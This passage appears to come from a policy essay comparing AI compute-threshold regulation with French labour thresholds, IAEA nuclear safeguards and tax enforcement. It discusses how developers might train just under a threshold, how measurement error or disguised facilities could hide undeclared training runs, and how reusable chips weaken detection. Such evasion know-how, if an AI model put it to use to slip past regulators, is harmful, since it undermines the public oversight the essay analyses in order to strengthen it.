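They found that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy loses 3.4% of GDP if French wages don't fully adjust, because some workers then lose their jobs, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely. The cluster appears in the records they used, but these totals depend heavily on the model because no one can directly observe how large French firms would be without the duties.

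Some of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. In 2022 Philippe Askenazy and colleagues reported that the cluster was far weaker in payroll records than in firms' self-reported figures, which suggests that much of it came from under-reporting. If so, the duties distort real employment less than the cluster implies. The Spanish study found much the same with revenue.

France responded in 2019 by delaying many duties until a firm has had at least 50 employees for five calendar years in a row. This delay makes it less costly to hire a 50th worker, but a similar one would be useless for AI because five years is longer than the commercial life of most models.

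An AI developer could stay below a threshold more easily than a French firm can. A firm that stays at 49 employees gives up all the work its next employee would do, while a developer that stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold of 10^26, gives up only 5% of its compute. If loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05, as OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020, the model's loss would be only about 0.3% higher than at the threshold. We should therefore expect some developers to stop just short once the duties become expensive, though the current duties are light compared with the roughly $140 million such a run would cost.

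These developers would do little extra damage, because a model just below the line is about as dangerous as one just above it. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that most risks vary continuously while thresholds don't. Developers would do more harm if they gave up useful capabilities by keeping their models small for years to avoid heavy duties, much as some French firms seem to have stayed small. There is no sign of this in AI yet.

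### Nuclear material and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

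Advisers from member states recommended these figures in the 1970s. They are higher than the amount in a finished weapon because they allow for material lost in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in the 1990s that the plutonium figure should be about 1 kilogram, but the IAEA has kept it at 8. The figure has been disputed and hard to change even though it is grounded in physics.

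The IAEA's traditional goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, with a 90% chance of success in the most demanding cases. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

In a large plant, measurement error can hide the loss of more than a bomb's worth of plutonium. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure this to within 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Using this measurement alone, inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, only if about 234 kilograms were missing. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

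The same problem applies to AI companies with a great deal of compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using enough chips at the end of 2025 to perform about 5.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. A 1% error in the records would be 5.4 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the EU's threshold. Regulators can easily find such a company's data centres but still be unable to tell from its total compute use whether it has done an undeclared training run.

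The IAEA's worst failures were at places that governments hadn't declared:

- In Iraq, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same centre.
- In Iran, an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.
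- In Syria, Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in 2007. The IAEA concluded four years later that it had very likely been a reactor.

The Syrian case suggests that a determined government could hide a fairly large AI cluster. American intelligence officials said that the builders had disguised the reactor's shape and planned to cool it with river water through buried pipes, so it needed no cooling tower. The reactor was similar in size to a North Korean one that produces about 25 megawatts of heat, which is more than twice the power at which satellites can reliably find ordinary data centres.

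The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the 1997 Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have brought into force. These countries must declare more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take dust samples, because nuclear work leaves tiny particles behind. Chemical analysis had already shown in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A trained AI model has no chemical traces to analyze, and its test scores indicate only roughly how much compute was used to train it.

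Countries with very small holdings of nuclear material (less than a kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium, among other limits) can sign a protocol that suspends most routine IAEA inspections. The IAEA tightened the protocol in 2005 after concluding that the original version gave it too little information about these countries. The protocol now excludes countries that have a nuclear facility or have decided to build one.

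Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% uranium-235, and manufacturers make fuel for many research reactors at 19.75%. This clustering just below the threshold is intended, because the fuel is much less useful for weapons than the nearly weapons-grade uranium it often replaced. Clustering below a compute threshold would bring a similar benefit only if the threshold were close to an amount of compute at which models become dangerous, and nobody knows of such an amount.

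Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws the most detailed comparison between AI and nuclear regulation. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of sensitive civilian goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments could therefore offer advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections.

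Belfield also says the comparison would weaken if, for instance, algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened to some extent since 2024. The concentration of chip factories still gives governments leverage, but the chips they fail to track have become more useful.

### Reusable chips and cheaper training

Chips differ from plutonium in several ways that affect how much a regulator loses by missing some.

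| | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner use them again? | No, a bomb destroys its plutonium | Yes, for one training run after another |
| Does the amount needed change? | Very little | It falls quickly as algorithms improve |
| How long does a hidden stock matter? | Thousands of years | Until the chips fail |
| Can someone copy the product? | No | Yes, at almost no cost |

A regulator can't treat a hidden cluster as equivalent to a single training run, because its chips can be reused. A thousand H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, so they could complete 16 runs of that size in four years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the last run, starting after 3.75 years, could achieve what takes about 1.9 × 10^26 operations today. A cluster too small to train a frontier model now could therefore later train a model as capable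 as today's frontier models, if its owner had access to the better algorithms.

If the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell by two-thirds each year, the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold would have to drop to 2.7 kilograms after one year and 0.1 after four, and inspectors would need to account for amounts they now largely ignore. Supporters of very low compute limits make the same argument for registering small clusters before they become dangerous.

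Plutonium is easier to regulate than AI chips in this respect, but harder in that it lasts much longer. Its main weapons isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material that inspectors missed in the 1970s is still a problem. Most AI chips bought today will fail or go out of use within about a decade. A government that began recording every sale now would gradually learn about most of the world's working chips, even if it never found those that had already disappeared.

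### When one missed source is enough

The choice between large and small targets also depends on how much harm a missed one can do:

expected harm = sources missed × chance that each causes harm × harm from each

If a tax office overlooks 1,000 people who each evade $5,000, it loses $5 million. Catching them might cost more than that, and no single case threatens the government's finances. In 2021, unpaid tax on the least visible types of income came to about 3.7% of all the tax Americans owed, a large sum but one the government could do without.

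Suppose instead that regulators overlook 1,000 AI clusters, and that each has a one in a million chance each year of producing a model that helps someone kill a million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year no one would die. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how years without an accident, which would reassure a tax office, could mislead an AI regulator.

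Nuclear regulation is the closest comparison for harm of this kind. Governments went furthest in pursuing hidden sites there, but they did so late. The Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's programme, which a war had interrupted before Iraq could build a bomb. Tax offices and water agencies can safely wait to see what they have missed before extending their rules. AI regulators can do the same for dangers like July's attack on Hugging Face, which the company survived, but not for a disaster on the scale MIRI fears.
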